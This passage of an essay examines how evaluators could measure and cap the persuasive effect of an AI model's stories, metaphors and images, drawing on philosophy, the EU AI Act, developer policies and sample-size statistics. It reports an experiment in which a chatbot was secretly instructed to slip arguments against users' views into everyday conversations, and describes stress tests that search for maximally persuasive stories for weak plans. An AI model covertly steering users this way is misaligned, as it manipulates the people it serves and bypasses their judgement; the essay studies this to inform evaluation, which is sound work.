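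If the model had made up Ruth and presented her as real, that would probably count as manipulation under all four accounts. The storytelling prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues tested comes close to this, because it required an invented acquaintance. Invented witnesses are an easy case for an evaluation, and a rule against deception already covers them.

For the harder cases, a single manipulation score would hide the disagreement. Barnhill has argued more recently that defining manipulation often matters less in applied ethics than identifying the specific feature that prompts the charge and asking whether it is a problem. That seems right for AI too. Evaluators can report how much less sensitive readers became to the strength of arguments, what readers noticed, which false beliefs they formed and how the model chose its rhetorical device, and leave others to decide which of these to limit.

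### What a plain argument leaves out

There is a strong case against treating plain argument as the only respectable way to persuade, although the discussion so far may seem to do so.

People can know a fact without grasping it. A resident may have read "12 collisions a year" every spring without giving it much thought. Moran (1989), in *Seeing and Believing*, points out that changing someone's beliefs is not the only way to change their mind. Much of philosophy and literature aims to give people a more vivid appreciation of something they already know, or a better sense of what is important and what is trifling. If the description of Ruth on the kerb makes the resident realise that each of the 12 collisions left a person with a hurt wrist or worse, the resident now understands the figure better.

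Camp's view that a metaphor can offer a perspective supports this, because a list of facts doesn't supply one. Someone has to notice that the four-minute delay and the hurt wrist belong in the same decision before they can weigh them. In *Narrative Testimony* (2021), the philosopher Rachel Fraser argues that much of what we learn from other people comes as narrative, and that this makes us depend on them far more richly than single assertions do. When the neighbour tells us about Ruth, we rely on her to choose what is worth mentioning as well as to report what happened. This reliance gives a dishonest narrator more power, but we could hardly learn about other people's lives without it.

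Moral argument often needs imagination as well. To apply the Golden Rule, people have to imagine being treated the way they plan to treat others. A ban on influencing people with anything except premises and conclusions would rule out asking them to do this.

There is also no neutral form to use instead. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, but if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Putting £200,000 beside five collisions, as the plain argument about Weir Road does, already suggests that people should trade one against the other.

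Having to choose some form for a message doesn't excuse a campaigner for choosing the one that makes a bad plan look good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a packed subway car who can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. He could have avoided that bump, even though some bumping was inevitable.

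Despite this objection, stories can still be defended as aids to understanding, but the defence covers only some of them. A story that helps people appreciate the facts shouldn't make them less sensitive to the quality of a plan. In Krause and Rucker's experiment on a flu medicine, a story made strong facts less effective, so it is hard to say that it helped people appreciate them. The defence is right that form can inform people, but experiments are needed to find out whether a chatbot's stories do so.

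### Why a metaphor is hard to answer

People can reply to an argument by denying a premise, but Moran explains that this works badly against metaphors because a metaphor gets its hearers to see one thing in terms of another. They still do so when someone denies the sentence, turns it into a question or puts it in quotation marks. For example, "No man is an island" has us think of people as islands even as we reject the idea. Similarly, an opponent who tells a meeting that "Weir Road is not bleeding" repeats the image of bleeding.

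A speaker can exploit this by announcing that he won't stoop to comparing his rival with a hyena. He has then made the comparison but can deny having made it. Moran also discusses the critic Kenneth Burke's example of a politician who defends a policy with the image of a mother instead of the abstract idea of security. The image evokes tradition and affection without committing the politician to any claim about them. The audience also treats these ideas as its own discoveries rather than as claims by someone who may be unreliable.

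Pictures are even harder to report on neutrally. Moran recalls a tabloid that reported, with apparent sympathy, that a cruel puppet had made Princess Diana cry, and printed a full-page picture of the puppet. A newspaper can quote a sentence without asserting it, but reprinting a picture repeats its effect. Anyone who shows people a misleading AI-generated image in order to correct it faces the same problem.

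But Moran doesn't think metaphors are irresistible. A reader can understand one without believing it. He also rejects Davidson's view that the speaker communicates nothing beyond the literal words. Whoever wrote the line about the artery had beliefs about the road that made the comparison seem apt, and others can dispute those beliefs. An opponent can answer "Collisions have been at 12 for two years" without using the metaphor.

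Moran argues from examples rather than experiments. In experiments, metaphorical words have had very little effect on attitudes on average, so the picture that stays in a reader's mind after a denial may often have little effect on opinion. Researchers could test this by following the artery leaflet with one of three replies: a denial that repeats the metaphor, a plain correction, or a rival metaphor. If Moran is right, the denial that repeats the metaphor should be the least effective.

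### What European law prohibits

The EU's AI Act (2024) draws the line in a different place. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. As adopted in 2024, it prohibits them only if the following are also true:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
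- It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition resembles Sunstein's account, and the mention of subliminal techniques resembles the hidden-influence view. A distorting effect on people's behaviour is enough, so nobody has to prove that a company intended it.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) give examples involving pictures and sound. Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice, images hidden inside other images, and spoken messages masked by other sounds. Background sounds or images that people can perceive, and that change their mood, for instance by making them more anxious, can count as manipulative if they influence behaviour enough to cause significant harm. The guidelines treat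 persuasion as lawful when it is transparent and respects people's autonomy, even if it appeals to emotions as well as reason.

The photograph of children cycling down a sunny Weir Road is in plain view, so it isn't subliminal. Even if it made residents much worse at judging the plan, supporting a road closure would rarely cause anyone significant harm. The clause would be far more relevant to a chatbot that used a touching story about a miracle cure to talk someone out of cancer treatment.

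The harm condition makes sense for a prohibition with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But it makes the clause a poor guide to what an evaluation should measure. Even if a model raised support for bad arguments by several points across an electorate, it would be hard to show significant harm from any one decision.

### What developers tell their models

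Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) combines several of the philosophers' tests. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's idea of a fitting emotion. The constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

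These rules cover form as well as content, since a true story can still appeal to an irrelevant emotion. They don't set out how to judge a particular metaphor or picture. The disclosure test may also miss the devices that matter most here, because a model could readily disclose that it had used a metaphor, such as calling a road an artery.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, similarly told models not to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Selective emphasis is partly a matter of form, and is close to what Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca called presence. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. Respect for human agency could rule out a story that stops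 people weighing the figures, but the value is broad, so the model must judge which stories do this.

Rules about steering users also don't cover cases where the user is trying to persuade someone else. A campaigner who asks for a leaflet about Ruth knows it is meant to move people, but the residents who read it never talk to the model. Anthropic's constitution doesn't treat persuasive writing that a user has requested as lying. That is sensible, since people have always hired others to write their speeches, but a model could follow its rules in every conversation and still produce thousands of leaflets that make weak plans look strong. An evaluation should therefore test the messages a model writes for other people to send as well as what it says to its own users.

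## Setting an upper limit on the effect

An experiment that finds no significant form effect may have had too few participants to detect one. To set an upper limit, evaluators must show that their data rule out any effect larger than a figure they chose in advance. For a limit of 1 percentage point, this takes thousands of readers and dozens of message pairs, and the result applies only to the kind of messages they tested. Neither Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation nor the EU's Code of Practice gives a numerical limit for persuasion of any kind.

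### When "no significant effect" means very little

Suppose 250 residents read the story about Ruth, 250 read a plain version with the same claims, and support for the closure is 1 point higher among the story's readers. If support has a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of this difference is 2.2 points and the 95% interval runs from −3.4 to 5.4. The evaluator could truthfully report that the story had no significant effect. But the data are also compatible with a true effect of 5 points, which is larger than most estimates for metaphors.

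Smaller experiments have wider confidence intervals, so they are less likely to find a significant effect. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could get one by recruiting fewer people.

A non-inferiority test removes this incentive. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. Here, the evaluator picks a limit, say 1 point, and starts from the assumption that the story adds at least that much. The data have to overturn that assumption. In practice, the evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound and checks whether it is below the limit:

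upper bound = estimate + 1.645 × standard error = 1 + 1.645 × 2.2 ≈ 4.7 percentage points

So this experiment shows only that the story probably adds less than 4.7 points. If the estimate were 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.2, the upper bound would be 0.8. That effect would be statistically significant but still below the limit.

An equivalence test checks both directions, for example to show that the effect is between −1 and +1. It is the better choice if a negative effect would also matter, such as a story making good arguments less convincing.

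Some published results already imply quite tight limits. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the estimate for the storytelling prompt has an upper bound of about 0.4 points. This bound doesn't apply to the effect of form alone, because the prompt also changed the claims.

### How many readers it takes

The number of readers per version depends on the standard deviation (SD) and on the distance between the limit and the true effect:

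readers per version = 2 × SD² × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (limit − true effect)²

The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly passing a story at 5%, and the 0.84 gives a story that should pass an 80% chance of passing. With a standard deviation of 25, a limit of 1 point and a true effect of zero, the formula gives about 7,700 people per group.

Asking people for their opinion before they read the message reduces this number a lot. If the earlier answer correlates at 0.8 with the later one, it accounts for 64% of the variation (0.8²), and the evaluator needs only 36% as many readers, or about 2,800. The earlier question could give away the purpose of the study, so it is safer to ask it a few weeks earlier, among questions on other topics.

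| Goal | Readers per version | With an earlier rating |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an average metaphor (d = 0.14, or 3.5 points) | 800 | 290 |
| Show that the effect is below 2 points, if it is really 0 | 1,900 | 700 |
| Show that the effect is below 1 point, if it is really 0 | 7,700 | 2,800 |
| Show that the effect is between −1 and +1, if it is really 0 | 10,700 | 3,900 |
| Show that the effect is below 1 point, if it is really 0.5 | 30,900 | 11,100 |

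The last row is the most likely to surprise evaluators. If stories really add half a point, the distance to the limit is halved, so the experiment needs four times as many readers. An evaluator who expects a small effect should choose a limit well above it before seeing the data.

### More readers can't replace more messages

These figures assume that every story has the same effect. Suppose instead that the form effect varies between message pairs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the evaluator tests 20 pairs. The choice of pairs then adds its own standard error:

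2 / √20 ≈ 0.45 percentage points

Adding more readers can't reduce this error. With 2,800 readers per version, the readers contribute a standard error of 0.40, which combines with this error of 0.45 to give √(0.40² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.60. The chance that a harmless set of stories passes then falls from 80% to about 50%. Even with unlimited readers, that chance would reach only about 72%.

With 100 pairs, the error from the choice of pairs falls to 0.2 points. About 3,700 readers per version, or 37 for each text, would then restore the 80% chance.

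A model could also write a new pair for every reader. The 2-point variation between pairs would then hardly matter, since the variation between people is 25 points. But someone would have to check thousands of pairs for mismatched claims, so 100 well-checked pairs are probably a better use of effort.

Some stories can also be very effective even when the average effect is below the limit. If the average effect is zero and the effects of individual stories follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, one story in 20 adds more than 3.3 points.

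### Which outputs the limit covers

A limit applies only to the model, instructions, topics and readers in the experiment. Models differ quite a lot in how persuasive they are. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found that Claude models persuaded people most and Grok least. A limit for Grok's stories would be weak evidence about Claude's, and a new version of either model would need its own test.

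The effect also depends on the instructions given to the model. A random sample of ordinary replies shows how a model writes when nobody is trying to make it as persuasive as possible. A campaigner with a poor plan for Weir Road could ask for the most moving story possible, read 40 drafts and print the best one. If one story in 20 adds more than 3.3 points, the 40 drafts will probably include about two that do.

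### Searching for the strongest version

A stress test copies that campaigner's method but keeps the claims fixed. The evaluator tells the model to write the most persuasive stories it can from those claims, measures which story persuades people most, and then tests that story on new people.

For Weir Road, the list should describe the weak plan, which prevents one collision a year, because stories seem to help weak arguments most. The model writes 40 stories. Checkers remove any that add a claim, and the model replaces them. Two thousand residents who have already given their opinion of the plan then read one story each, so each story has 50 readers. Finally, 2,800 new residents read the winning story and another 2,800 read the plain version.

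The new readers are essential because the winning story's first score will be partly luck. With 50 readers per story and an earlier rating, each story's average has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will typically appear 6.3 points better than the average story when it is only 3.0 points better. Reporting the first readers' result would therefore make the gain from the search look about twice as large as it is.

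If the winner beats the plain version by 3 points among the new readers, the upper bound is 3 + 1.645 × 0.40 ≈ 3.7 points. This bound applies only to what one search found for one topic, so the evaluator should repeat the search on other topics.

Evaluators would find stronger stories by testing more candidates, though with diminishing returns. If they could always identify the best story, the best of 10 would be about 3.1 points above average, the best of 100 about 5.0 and the best of 1,000 about 6.5. Evaluators should therefore report how many candidates they tried, and developers should assume that a well-funded campaign could try more.

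The same procedure works for metaphors, where only the argument's opening sentence changes, and for pictures, where only the image beside the text changes. Instead of testing every candidate on people, evaluators could train a reward model to pick the best one, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. They would have to check the claims again after selection, because that reward model also scored replies with more claims higher. Simulated readers seem too unreliable to choose the best candidate, but they might help discard the worst drafts.

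Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) already includes the reasoning behind a stress test. It warns that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the developer puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative.

A successful stress test produces a collection of unusually persuasive stories for bad plans. Evaluators should therefore use an invented town, explain the purpose to participants afterwards, and consider carefully whether to publish the most persuasive stories. But people may care less about an invented road, so the measured limit may not apply to a debate they care about.

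### Eight weeks of covert arguments

An upper limit on the effect of one reading doesn't apply to the combined effect of 20. If each reading added 1 point and none of the effect faded, the total would be 20 points.

The longest relevant experiment tested repeated arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular payments to everyone. This version could add one or two sentences of argument whenever a conversation touched on a subject like jobs or taxes. Everyone else kept the unmodified chatbot, and at the end of the eight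 weeks some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view of UBI.

The covert arguments shifted the share of people who supported a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a three-question scale of attitudes to UBI, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

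The interval around the 1-point result runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the effect could be larger than 1 point. The three-question scale is more precise. Its interval for the covert arguments ends at 0.069 standard deviations, which is a useful upper limit for this particular treatment. That would be about 1.7 points on the Weir Road scale.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw UBI mentioned.

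Rarity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the intended argument, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose chats suggested few, but were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the open chat.

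The covert arguments also had a downside for the chatbot's provider. People who received them were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Whether small effects build up depends on how fast they fade. In an earlier test on the same platform, chats that praised social media shifted people's views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 (60%) remained three weeks later, a loss of about 16% a week. If a weekly message added half a point and faded at this rate, the total would be about 2.4 points after eight weeks and would level off at about 3.2. This is only a rough guide, because the three-week estimate is uncertain and the calculation assumes that the eighth message works as well as the first. In the UBI experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign of a build-up. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned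 follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, so the experiment can't show how long either effect lasted.

We can't learn much from this about stories, metaphors or pictures, because the instructions asked the chatbot to argue for or against UBI. A metaphor could spread differently, because a chatbot that calls crime a virus can use the word in every answer about crime without raising the subject itself. Users might also be less suspicious of a metaphor, since readers of the Addison reports rarely thought it had influenced them. Pairing a candidate with pleasant pictures seems to work better with repetition, up to about 20 times.

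The same platform could test this. Two versions of the chatbot would make the same claims whenever a user raised the subject, but one would always use the same metaphor. The UBI experiment's standard error of 0.018 standard deviations would be 0.45 points on the Weir Road scale. If the metaphor had no effect, an experiment with that precision would have about a 70% chance of showing that it adds less than 1 point over eight weeks.

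Enormous persuasive effects outside experiments would probably be hard to miss, but a 1-point effect spread across an electorate would be very easy to miss. The lack of visible cases therefore has the same weakness as a non-significant result from a small experiment. Some writers still find it reassuring. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that models are superhuman persuaders in studies but that there is no evidence of such persuasion in the wild. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that turning this ability into real influence may be harder than it looks.

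### Thresholds that companies and regulators use

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and doesn't give a number for "substantially".

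Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which should give a warning before a model reaches the level. A model that reaches that level can still go on sale if the company judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough and supports that judgement with a safety case.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, including an assessment against this level, a section on drawing out the model's capabilities and one on independent external testing. For any such assessment, the upper bound is the right figure to compare with a threshold, because a model's true effect could easily be above the threshold when the estimate is just below it.

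A form effect could help a model reach the level without anyone recognising the effect. The flip cards used by Akbulut and colleagues made different claims from Gemini's conversations, so their experiments couldn't have shown whether good storytelling caused Gemini's effect.

The researchers could fix this by adding one group that talks with the same model, instructed to make the same claims in plain language. Their study had 10,101 participants in three groups, and the roughly 3,400 in each exceeds the 2,800 needed to show that an average form effect is below 1 point, provided earlier ratings predict later ones well enough. That isn't enough to set the same limit separately for each topic and country. With nine combinations, each group would have about 370 people in each combination, and even an estimate of zero would leave an upper bound of 1.8 points.

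Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Article 5 of the Act prohibits certain manipulative practices, while under the Code, developers of the most advanced models are asked to assess what their models could do. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks they must consider, along with cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the same four as the primary risks in its own framework.

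Under the Code, developers define their own measurable levels of risk. A company could define a level by a form effect, such as the gain from the best story in a stress test, but it could also satisfy the Code with a measure of total persuasion that doesn't isolate the form effect.

OpenAI and Anthropic have paid less attention to persuasion in their own frameworks. OpenAI made it one of four tracked risks in its 2023 Preparedness Framework, then removed it in the April 2025 version and left it to other policies, such as its usage rules. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for dangerous weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion. Anthropic measured persuasive arguments in 2024 as research, and the results didn't trigger any precautions. However, in 2025 both companies signed the Code, which commits them to assessing harmful manipulation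 for the models it covers.

A threshold for form effects would need to specify a device, the size of the search and the largest effect allowed. For example, a developer could commit to extra safeguards unless a search through 40 stories on each of 25 topics shows, with 95% confidence, that the most persuasive story on each topic adds less than 3 points on average to support for weak plans. Choosing 3 points would still be a value judgement, but outsiders could check whether the model had met the threshold.
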